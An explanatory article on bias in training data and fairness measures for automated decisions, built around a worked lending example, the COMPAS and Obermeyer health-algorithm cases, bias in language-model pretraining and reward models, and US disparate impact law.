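# Bias in training data and real-time fairness constraints in AI systems

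## What a discriminatory outcome is and how it is measured

Lenders, employers, courts and public agencies use software to predict things about people, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, and base decisions partly on those predictions. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) lists other uses, including online advertising, pretrial detention, screening for child maltreatment and welfare eligibility. In most of these systems, a program derives the decision rule from records of past cases. If those records reflect earlier discrimination, or describe some groups less accurately than others, the rule can treat people unequally by race, sex or another characteristic even if nobody intended it to.

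Engineers can correct for bias in training data before a system goes into use, and they can also adjust the system's decisions while it runs. Whether these changes reduce discrimination, and whom they disadvantage, depends first on how one measures discrimination. Several measures are in common use, and outside special cases no system can satisfy all of them.

### From past cases to a decision

A lender that wants to predict repayment begins with files on earlier borrowers. Each file contains features, such as income and credit history, and a *label*, which is the recorded answer the model will learn to predict. Here the label is whether the borrower repaid. A learning algorithm adjusts a formula until its outputs fit the labels as closely as possible across all the files. One old method, least squares, minimises the sum of the squared differences between output and label. The finished model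 takes a new applicant's features and returns a score, ideally the share of people with those features who repay.

The lender turns the score into a decision by setting a threshold and approving everyone above it. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan show that a threshold of one half produces the fewest errors. That is the right aim only if both kinds of error cost the same, and in lending they do not. The chapter gives an example in which a bad loan costs six times what a good loan earns, so the lender needs a six in seven chance of repayment, about 86%, to break even. The threshold is therefore a business choice, separate from the model, and much of the argument about fairness is about where to set it.

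### Bias, unequal outcomes and unlawful discrimination

People use the word "bias" for several different problems. Mitchell and colleagues use *statistical bias* to mean a systematic mismatch between the training data and the world as it currently is. Some mismatches come from sampling, as when a lender trains a model on one part of the population and applies it to another. Others come from measurement. For example, immigrant communities have historically borrowed and repaid more through informal channels, so bank records understate how reliably their members repay. Mitchell and colleagues use *societal bias* for cases where the data accurately record objectionable circumstances.

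Outcomes are unequal when decisions differ between groups, as when one group gets loans at a higher rate than another. This can happen without any statistical bias. A lender with flawless records who approved exactly the people who would repay would still approve a larger share of whichever group repays more often. Statistical bias can also produce equal outcomes. If the records understate repayment in a group that actually repays more often than the rest, a model trained on them may approve every group at the same rate, and the equal rates will hide the error.

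Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion, and a skewed data set or a gap in approval rates is not enough on its own to establish it. US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. A *protected group* is a group of people who share a characteristic, such as sex or race, on the basis of which the law or a policy forbids discrimination.

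### One lender, 1,000 applicants

Suppose 600 people from group A and 400 from group B apply to a lender for the same loan, and the groups differ in a protected characteristic. In group A, 360 people would repay, and in group B, 160 would. The *base rate*, the share of a group that actually has the outcome in question, is therefore 60% in A and 40% in B. The lender's model approves 330 people from A, of whom 300 repay, and 120 from B, of whom 100 repay.

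| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Approved, and repay | 300 | 100 |
| Approved, and default | 30 | 20 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 60 | 60 |
| Refused, and would have defaulted | 210 | 220 |
| Base rate | 60% | 40% |
| Approval rate | 55% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 83% | 62.5% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Share of approved people who repay | 91% | 83% |

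The simplest comparison, *demographic parity*, ignores repayment and holds when groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates. Here the rates are 55% for group A and 30% for group B. The *impact ratio* divides one group's rate by that of the most favoured group, which gives 30/55, or 0.55. According to *Classification*, some writers relate a ratio of 0.8 to the "80 percent rule" that appears in discussions of disparate impact law. To reach 0.8 with group A's approvals unchanged, the lender would have to approve 44% of group B, or 176 people. Only 160 people in group B would repay, so at least 16 of those loans would fail.

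*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can happen without malice when the lender has little data on one group. Second, demographic parity rules out perfect prediction when the groups repay at different rates. A lender who approved exactly the 520 people who would repay would approve 60% of A and 40% of B, an impact ratio of 0.67. One advantage of demographic parity over the measures that follow is that it does not use the labels, which here are the repayment records. If those records are wrong or reflect past injustice, any measure that treats them as the truth will have the same fault.

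Hardt and his co-authors proposed an alternative, *equal opportunity*, which holds when the system approves the same share of qualified people in each group. This share, called the true positive rate, is 300 of 360 in group A and 100 of 160 in group B. The lender wrongly refuses 60 people in each group, but they make up one in six of the qualified people in group A and three in eight in group B.

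*Equalized odds* also requires the false positive rate, which here is the share of people who would default that the lender approves, to match across groups. The lender approves 30 of 240 such people in A and 20 of 240 in B. Both among people who would repay and among people who would default, those in group B are therefore less likely to get a loan than those in group A.

*Predictive parity* compares people who received the same decision, instead of people with the same outcome. It holds when approved people repay at the same rate in each group. This rate, called the positive predictive value (PPV), is 91% for group A and 83% for group B. Group B's approved borrowers default nearly twice as often as group A's, so a refused applicant from group A could argue that the lender was laxer with group B, although the same table also supports a complaint from group B.

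*Calibration* is the counterpart for scores before a threshold turns them into decisions. Among people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% should repay. Ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores, as *Classification* shows on US census data, provided that the features reveal group membership. Requiring calibration may therefore change a lender's behavior very little.

A real lender could not fill in the whole table, because it never learns whether the 550 refused applicants would have repaid. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this problem as "selective labels". The lender can calculate approval rates, the impact ratio and the PPV from its own records. To calculate the true and false positive rates, it has to make an assumption about the refused applicants, and a wrong assumption can make an unfair system look fair.

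All these measures compare groups, and an average over a group can conceal unfairness to particular people in it. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed *individual fairness*: a system should treat similar people similarly. They suppose that for any two applicants x and y there is a distance d(x, y), close to 0 if the two are alike for the purposes of the loan and close to 1 if they are very different. The system may decide partly by lottery, so each applicant has some probability of approval. With a yes-or-no decision, the condition is

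|P(x) − P(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

where P is that probability. If two applicants stand at a distance of 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other must have at least a 60% chance.

The two approaches can conflict. The lender could reach demographic parity by approving 100 randomly chosen applicants from the 280 it refused in group B, which would raise that group's approval rate to 55%. Refused applicants from group A with the same finances would have no such chance, which would break the rule that similar people be treated similarly. The weak point of individual fairness is that it needs a metric for how alike two applicants are. Dwork and colleagues count the availability of such a metric among the most challenging aspects of their framework, and imagine a regulator or a civil rights organisation proposing one in public. Hardt and colleagues cite the difficulty of finding a suitable metric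 and use group rates instead.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose the lender sets out to improve and aims for a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.8 and a PPV of 0.9 in both groups. These two targets fix the false positive rate (FPR), and they fix it at different values. Write p for the base rate. Out of N people, pN would repay, and the lender approves TPR × pN of them. For each of these good borrowers it also takes on (1 − PPV)/PPV bad ones. Dividing the number of bad borrowers by the (1 − p)N people who would default gives

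FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this relation, in slightly different notation, to prove that predictive parity and equal error rates cannot both hold when base rates differ.

In group A, the lender would approve 288 people who repay and 32 who default, and those 32 are 13.3% of 240. In group B, it would approve 128 who repay and about 14 who default, or 5.9% of 240. The difference comes entirely from the first factor, p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 in group A and 0.67 in group B and doesn't change when the model is adjusted.

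The lender could instead equalise the error rates and give up predictive parity. With a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups, equalized odds holds. But 92% of group A's borrowers would then repay, compared with 84% of group B's, and the lender would approve 52% of group A's applicants and 38% of group B's, so demographic parity fails too. When base rates differ, equalized odds and demographic parity can both hold only if the true and false positive rates are equal, so that the lender approves good and bad risks at the same rate.

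Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict exists in the scores themselves, before a threshold discards any of their information. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores in both groups for people who would repay, and equal average scores in both groups for people who would not. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

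A few lines of algebra show why. If a score is calibrated, its average over a group equals the group's base rate, p. Let x be the average score of people who would repay and y the average score of people who would default, with the same x and y in both groups. Then p = px + (1 − p)y. For group A, where p = 0.6, this reduces to 0.6(1 − x) = 0.4y. For group B, where p = 0.4, it reduces to 0.4(1 − x) = 0.6y. Both equations hold only when x = 1 and y = 0, which means everyone who would repay scores 1 and everyone who would default scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same, and imperfect scores could satisfy both.

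Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups have nearly equal base rates or prediction is nearly perfect. The proof doesn't depend on how the score is produced, so a panel of human loan officers faces the same constraint as an algorithm. These results don't excuse the lender in the example, whose model fails every group measure computed above. The theorems limit how many gaps the lender can close at once, but they don't determine which one it should close.

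### The COMPAS dispute

These results came out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and compared them with later arrest records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score above "low" as a flag for higher risk. A false positive is a flagged person who did not reoffend within two years. Unlike a loan approval, a positive prediction here is bad for the person.

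Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45% of those who were black and 23% of those who were white. Among defendants who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of those who were black and 48% of those who were white as low risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion. The company based its defence on predictive parity, meaning that flagged defendants reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. ProPublica's own tables support this, showing that 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. The two sides also disagreed about samples. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* defended including people with shorter follow-up in one of its analyses, arguing that the statistical technique could take time into account. But the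 main disagreement, which did not depend on the samples, was about which measure defined fairness, and each side had calculated its own measure correctly.

Chouldechova connected the two numbers. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and when base rates differ this much, a tool whose flags are equally reliable in both groups must have unequal error rates. ProPublica's tables allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap in false positive rates comes from the difference in base rates. If COMPAS had had its overall PPV (61%) and true positive rate (63%) in both groups, the formula would still give false positive rates of about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. That gap of about 16 points is most of the observed gap of 21 points.

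The base rates may be inaccurate. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the defendants by screening date and found an important error in the data sets ProPublica had built. A more basic problem is that the records show arrests rather than offences. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, the data will overstate that group's rate of offending, and equal reliability in predicting arrest will be a poor defence against a charge of discrimination.

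Chouldechova adds that statistics alone cannot decide the matter, because it also depends on how a court uses the score. If a flag leads to a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates mean that people who will not reoffend face harsher penalties, on average, in one group than in the other. The same imbalance has quite different implications if a flag leads to extra support, as with some tools that federal probation officers use.

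### Where a correction can act

A lender that has chosen a measure can intervene at four points.

A lender can change the training data, for instance by correcting labels or giving some files more weight, so that later models learn from better data. It can also change the training itself by adding a *fairness constraint*, a limit on the gap between groups. *Classification* notes that this can preserve the most accuracy or profit, because the algorithm searches for the best model under the constraint, but that it requires access to the raw data and the training process. A lender that bought its model from a vendor may not have that access.

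The lender can also change the approval thresholds without retraining the model. It might approve members of group B at a somewhat lower score than members of group A, so that the true positive rates match. This works on any model, including one whose inner workings are secret. The usual objection is that it explicitly uses a person's group to make the decision.

The remaining option is *runtime correction*, which changes a deployed system's outputs as each case arrives. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) distinguishes older methods, which modify the decision-maker once before deployment, from a *fairness shield*, a separate program that tracks the sequence of decisions during use and overrides some of them.

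### Two senses of "real time"

"Real time" can mean two different things when applied to fairness. In one sense, a system applies a fixed rule to each new case as it arrives. For example, once engineers have set separate thresholds for groups A and B, the system can apply them in milliseconds. Such a rule doesn't take earlier decisions into account, so the system treats applicant number 1,000 the same way whatever it decided about the previous 999.

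A controller keeps a running record of decisions and uses it to make the next one. If approvals in one group have fallen too far behind those in another, it may approve someone whom the model would have refused. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) contrast this view of fairness, as a property of a sequence of decisions over time, with the traditional one, in which an analyst evaluates a system once on a fixed data set. They also distinguish monitors, which only estimate how fair the sequence is, from enforcers, which can overwrite decisions to keep its fairness within a target range.

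The distinction matters because a rule that is fair on average can produce an unfair run of decisions, and a short run is weak evidence about the rule. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes an employer who has seen six candidates, three from each group, and hired one from the first group and two from the second. The gap in hiring rates is already one third, but nobody could reasonably expect parity after six decisions. A gap that persisted after 1,000 decisions would be alarming.

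By then it is also hard to undo. Cano and colleagues show that the t-th decision can move a running average by at most 1/t, which is ten percentage points at the tenth decision and a tenth of a point at the thousandth. The lender in the example has approved 120 of 400 people from group B. If it began correcting only now, it would have to approve all of the next 223 applicants from group B, whatever their prospects of repaying, to bring that group's running approval rate to 55%.

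## Finding out how a model learned its bias

A lender cannot tell from the gap in approval rates between groups A and B alone what caused it. The lender's records may be wrong, or they may include too few people from group B, and fixing one problem may not fix the other. A lender with access to the training files can test for each.

### Labels that record past prejudice

Suppose the lender trains a successor model on its old decisions, with "approved" as the label instead of "repaid". The 60 creditworthy applicants it refused in group B, 37.5% of the group's creditworthy applicants, now serve as examples of bad applicants. A successor that reproduced the old decisions exactly would score 100% for accuracy and repeat every wrongful refusal, so an accuracy test against these labels cannot detect the problem.

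An experiment on the people who made the past decisions can help show whether the training labels are biased. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes giving professionals pairs of profiles that differ only in a detail such as a name associated with one ethnic group. If loan officers approve fewer of the profiles with that group's names, their past approvals are unreliable as training labels. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to vary as a name and the experiment can therefore understate discrimination.

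*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes Amazon's attempt to automate recruitment, drawing on five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team built 500 models for different jobs and locations to rate applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from CVs that the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Dastin does not report which recorded outcome the models predicted, so we cannot separate the effect of prejudice in earlier hiring from the effect of having few CVs from women.

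### Why deleting the group column fails

Amazon's engineers edited the programs to treat those terms as neutral. But the models recognised about 50,000 terms, and they also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Such words are *proxies*, features that carry information about group membership without naming the group. Dastin's sources said that, despite the edits, the models might still sort people in other discriminatory ways. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people almost at random. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

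Proxies are common outside CVs too. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that an address predicts race fairly accurately in many settings. A person's vocabulary can also indicate gender. A learning algorithm gives weight to a proxy whenever it helps to predict the label. This happens when the labels are prejudiced, but also when they are accurate and base rates differ between groups. If group B has a lower repayment rate and most people in a postcode belong to group B, the model may lower the score of everyone who lives there.

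To find out how much the other features reveal about group, the lender can delete the group column and train a second model to predict group from them. Guessing "A" every time would be right for 60% of applicants, so if the second model is right for 95%, deleting the column removed little information about group. That result would show only that the lending model could sort people by group. To check whether it does, the lender can compare approval rates for people with similar finances whose other features point to different groups.

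### A target that stands in badly for what matters

Labels can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that US health systems use to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The program is meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its training label was the cost of each patient's care in the coming year.

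The researchers obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and linked them to diagnoses, test results and insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients for the extra care if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers could then check whether Black and white patients with the same score had the same costs, and whether they were equally sick.

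Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, hypertension and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. Both results hold because, among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, childcare, distrust and discrimination by doctors. The program did not use race as a feature, so removing race from its inputs was not a possible fix.

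The researchers simulated a correction to estimate how many Black patients the program passed over. They replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on patients' actual illnesses, which a real program would have to predict.

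In a second experiment, closer to something a developer could do, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest. "Avoidable" costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
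|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the selected patients. The selected group then accounted for more of the illness and less of the total spending. A hospital that mainly wanted to save money would count the lower share of spending as a loss.

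Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from a random draw among people with the same scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This reduction was measured on records, and the paper does not report whether patients later received better care.

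The same test works elsewhere if the auditor can measure the real aim separately from the label. People with equal scores should do equally well on that measure, whatever their group. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method based on how well a model can learn each candidate label for each group. Its developers used it to compare the same three labels on 1,024 patients, 3% of the available records, and reported that this small sample was enough to identify the least biased label.

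### Too few examples of a group

Most training methods minimise the total error over all training examples, so a small group has little influence on the result. Suppose that each ten-point rise in the ratio of debt to income lowers the chance of repayment by ten percentage points in group A but by only two in group B, and that the ratio has the same distribution in both. If the lender fits one line to 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B, without using group membership, the slope is the weighted average, a drop of 6.8 points. With 950 applicants from group A and 50 from group B, the drop would be 9.6 points, which is nearly right for group A but almost five times too steep for group B.

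US mortgage data contain a hint of this pattern. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) reports that lenders denied Hispanic or Latino applicants more often overall, but among applicants with debt ratios above 80%, they denied 75% of Hispanic or Latino applicants and 80% of everyone else. A single model fitted to all applicants could therefore overstate how much a high debt ratio raises a Hispanic or Latino applicant's chance of denial. Deleting the group column makes this problem worse, because the model can no longer fit a separate slope for each group. A similar shortage of training data probably contributes to the higher error rates of some face-analysis systems on Black people.

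The lender can test whether it has too few files from group B by training on 100, 200 and then 400 of them and measuring the error on new cases from that group each time. If the error keeps falling, more files will help. If it levels off well above group A's, the more likely causes are features that describe group B poorly, a model too simple to fit both groups, or a faulty label.

### Outcomes known only for accepted people

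The lender has repayment records for only its 450 borrowers, and the apparent base rates in those files are 91% for group A and 83% for group B, instead of 60% and 40%. An audit limited to those files would find no wrongly refused applicants in either group, because everyone in the files received a loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which testing credit models on approved applicants gave systematically wrong estimates of both accuracy and fairness for the full pool. Bail records have the same gap, since nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

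*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows theoretically that a model trained on records selected by a prejudiced person can favor the group that person was prejudiced against. Suppose loan officers see things in an interview that never reach the file, and demand more of group B. The people they approve from group B will then be better risks than their files suggest. A model trained on those files will overrate group B, and will do so more if the officers were more prejudiced. The argument holds only if the label is the true outcome, such as repayment, rather than the officers' decision.

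Evidence from hiring is less encouraging. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) used an employer's records to compare ways of choosing whom to interview. Standard supervised learning, which favours people who resemble past successes, raised the share of interviewees whom the firm went on to hire but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the firm had. An alternative algorithm, which gave a scoring bonus to applicants about whom the records were least informative, also raised the hiring rate and increased diversity. But according to the trade publication HR Dive, Li noted that this algorithm selected fewer women than the supervised models, because the men varied more in education, geography and race and so received larger bonuses.

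Lenders often fill the gap by "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as estimating the missing outcomes of refused applicants. In the version that *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out, the label for each person is

Ỹ = A·Y + (1 − A)·Ŷ

where A is 1 for an accepted person and 0 for a refused one, Y is the observed outcome and Ŷ a predicted one. The result depends heavily on Ŷ. In truth, 60 of the 280 refused people in group B would have repaid. If the lender's estimate were 28, it would calculate a true positive rate of 100/128, or 78%, instead of 62.5%, and most of the gap with group A would seem to vanish. The lender should therefore repeat the calculation under several assumptions. Better evidence would come from lending to a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse.

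### When a model exaggerates the data

A model can also produce a larger gap than its labels contain. Researchers call this *bias amplification*. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) measured it in models that identify activities and people in pictures. For an activity such as cooking, the bias score towards women is

b(cooking, woman) = c(cooking, woman) / [c(cooking, woman) + c(cooking, man)]

where c counts the pictures with that combination. Amplification is the difference between the score in the model's predictions on new pictures and the score in the training set. If women appear in 60% of the training pictures of cooking and the model reports a woman in 75% of comparable new ones, it has added 15 points.

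A model can exaggerate a bias in its data simply by reducing its errors. In the data, 60% of cooks are women. When a picture leaves the cook's sex unclear, always guessing "woman" is wrong 40% of the time, while guessing "woman" 60% of the time is wrong 48% of the time. Similarly, a lending model that knew only each applicant's group and approved anyone with a better than even chance of repaying would approve all of group A and none of group B. The lender's actual model exaggerates much less. The groups' base rates differ by 20 percentage points and their approval rates by 25.

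*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found in controlled experiments that models amplified bias mainly when they could recognise the group more easily than the thing they were supposed to predict. Lending can meet this condition, since an address may reveal more about race than about repayment. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that removing amplification reduces bias only to the level already in the training set.

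### Associations from text and pictures

Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text. No one labels the examples, since the correct answer is the word that comes next in the text. The model gets better at predicting words that often appear together, whether the pairing reflects grammar or a stereotype.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, followed this process through more than 780 saved versions of open models. They gave the models pairs of sentences that differed in one term, such as a sentence calling Italy's people lazy and another calling them diligent, and recorded which sentence each model rated as likelier. For two of the model families, they also measured how strongly the words go together in the training text, using *pointwise mutual information*:

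PMI(u, v) = log [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

The association between two words is zero if they appear together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they appear together more often. Pairs with a stronger stereotypical association in the text tended to produce a stronger preference in the model. In one model with a billion parameters, most of the rise in stereotyping came in the first 7% of pretraining, when the model also gained basic language ability.

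Image data have a similar effect. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent gender and race of people in a widely used set of captioned web images. Simple counts of how often each gender appears with particular words in the captions accounted for 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The result is a correlation and depends on machine-assigned labels of people's appearance, but it is a reason to check the training data first.

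Developers then tune a pretrained model on example answers and on human judgements of which answer is better. Studies disagree about how much bias this removes. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) found that only 28 of the 220 occupations they examined appeared more often with female terms than with male ones in the training text of the open model OLMo 7B. The pretrained model mentioned women even less than its training text did. After tuning on example answers, its output was more balanced, and after further training on preferences, it over-represented women in most occupations. This may be because the preferred answers in the training data had a smaller male skew than the rejected ones (12.8% against 20.4%). Yahia and colleagues, by contrast, found that tuning barely changed their models' preferences between paired sentences.

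Much of the disagreement may come from differences in measurement. Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words in free text and had to prompt the pretrained and tuned models differently. Even in their results, mentions of women increased less for traditionally male jobs than for other jobs. It seems easier for tuning to change how often women appear than to change which jobs the model associates with them.

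Preference training can also introduce bias. It often relies on a *reward model*, a program that learns from human comparisons to score answers, and developers then tune the language model towards higher scores. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models used to score answers and found that the direction of bias varied by topic. One leading reward model scored the stereotypical sentence higher in about 64% of sentence pairs about gender, 43% of pairs about race and 40% of pairs about religion. Over all pairs the figure was 51%, which looks neutral. Twelve of the 16 purpose-built reward models significantly favoured gender stereotypes, and none favoured the opposite.

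Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not test whether these scores change the language models that developers tune with them. The models that Yahia and colleagues studied had at most 13 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the largest commercial systems. A model's preference between two sentences also doesn't establish how it would treat a real applicant. Finding that out requires directly auditing a task such as CV screening. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to intervene during pretraining, but their comparisons suggest this will be difficult. Models trained without text from Reddit had less gender bias on both tests, but more racial bias on one test and less on the other. A company that buys a finished model can't change its pretraining, so it has to correct the outputs while the model is in use.

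### An order for the diagnosis

The lender should audit the label first, because error rates mean little if the recorded answers are wrong. It needs to find out who or what produced each label, and check whether people with equal scores also match on some other measure of the real aim. If the label fails, the lender needs a better one, and rebalancing the files will not help. If the lender copied group B's files until there were 600 of them, with old approvals still as the label, the files would include 240 creditworthy people from group B, 90 of them marked as refused, which is the same 37.5% as before. In the hospital study, more records from Black patients would only have made the estimate of their low care costs more precise.

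Next, the lender should try to predict group membership from the remaining features. If it can, deleting the group column offers little protection, and the lender should consider training with a fairness constraint or adjusting thresholds. It will need to keep a record of group membership to check either one.

The third check is to compare error rates by group as the training set grows. If the rate for group B keeps falling, the lender should collect more files from that group or give the existing ones more weight. If the rate has stopped falling, the lender should look for better features or a more flexible model. The lender should also compare the gap in the model's decisions with the gap in the labels. If the model has widened the gap, a constraint or a different threshold can narrow it.

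Finally, the lender should compare the people in the training files with everyone who applied, to see who is missing. Giving existing borrowers more weight cannot show how refused applicants would have repaid, and each round of refusals can leave the same gap in the next model's data. To fill it, the lender needs to approve a few applicants it would normally refuse and track their repayment after launch. In the meantime, it can still track demographic parity, which requires no repayment data.

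## Choosing a fairness target within the law

A lender that knows why groups A and B fare differently still has to decide which gap to close, since it cannot close all of them. The choice depends on what the decision gives people, whom each kind of mistake hurts, and how much the lender trusts its repayment records. It also depends on whether the lender wants to treat similar applicants alike or to repair past disadvantage. In the United States, the law forbids some ways of reaching the target, and federal and state officials disagree about which ones.

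### Matching the measure to the decision

A creditworthy applicant who is refused a loan may lose a house or a business, so a lender has good reason to compare true positive rates across groups. Approving someone who will default hurts the lender and can leave the borrower with a damaged credit record and no collateral. By contrast, showing a job advertisement to an unqualified person does almost no harm, so equal exposure across groups has little downside. In pretrial detention, a wrongly flagged defendant loses their liberty, so the false positive rate is the most pressing concern. A hospital with a fixed number of places in a care programme should check whether patients with equal scores are equally sick, because giving a place to one patient denies it to another.

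If the labels fail the tests in the previous section and no better label exists, equalising error rates will only make the model match the flawed labels at equal rates across groups. Demographic parity does not depend on the labels, but to justify it the lender must believe either that the groups do not differ in creditworthiness or that the difference should not affect approval rates.

Suppose the 20-point difference in base rates is real and exists because earlier lenders shut group B out of home ownership and the wealth that came with it. Equal opportunity takes that difference as given and requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. Someone who wants to repair the earlier exclusion will find this inadequate. But a loan the borrower can't repay is a poor remedy, and a grant, a guarantee or a smaller loan might work better than a lower approval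 threshold.

### Three possible targets for the lender

The case for demographic parity is strongest when the labels are unreliable, the benefit costs little to provide, or the difference in base rates is itself the injustice. The main objection is that extra approvals can do harm. If the lender reached an impact ratio of 0.8 by approving 56 more people from group B, chosen at random from those it had refused, about 12 would repay and 44 would default. With a bad loan costing six times what a good one earns, those 56 loans would lose as much as 252 good loans earn, while the lender's whole existing book earns the equivalent of 100. A lender that could rank the refused applicants would do much better, but some of the people it meant to help would still default.

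Equal opportunity compares approval rates among creditworthy people, who have the same claim to a loan. To match group A's true positive rate of 83%, the lender would need to approve 133 of the 160 creditworthy people in group B, 33 more than now. In practice, lowering the threshold to do this would also let in some people who default. A weakness of the measure is that it relies on the records to identify who is creditworthy. If the records missed another 40 creditworthy people in group B and the lender refused all of them, the measured rate would still be 83%, but the true rate would be 133 out of 200, or 67%.

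A group-blind rule applies one formula and one threshold to everybody. Two applicants with the same file get the same answer, nobody is refused a loan because of their group, and the lender can set the threshold where lending stops being profitable. However, the formula can still score one group inaccurately because of proxies or a shortage of that group's files. The lender in the example could have followed a group-blind rule exactly and still produced its present gap in wrongful refusals.

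For this lender, equal opportunity seems the most defensible target, because repayment is close to what the lender cares about and defaults are expensive for both sides. This argument depends on finding out whether refused applicants would have repaid, which requires the small random sample of extra loans described earlier. It would not hold if the lender had only old approvals as labels.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

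A lender that adds points to an application because the applicant belongs to group B commits disparate treatment, and good intentions alone do not make that lawful. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment law in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required diplomas and test scores that excluded many Black workers and had no demonstrated connection to job performance. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination.

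Courts usually examine a disparate-impact claim in three steps. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) traces the housing version of this test to a 2013 rule by the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The person suing must first show that a particular practice disproportionately affects a group. The defendant can then answer that the practice serves a legitimate need. Even if it does, the person suing can win by showing that another practice would meet the same need with a smaller effect on that group.

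Federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for the first step in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection. Under this *four-fifths guideline*, an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's ratio is 0.55. With 1,000 applicants, the 25-point gap is nearly eight times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A hiring tool with these figures would need a justification, but the ratio alone would not make it unlawful. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact under the guidelines if the difference is statistically and practically significant.

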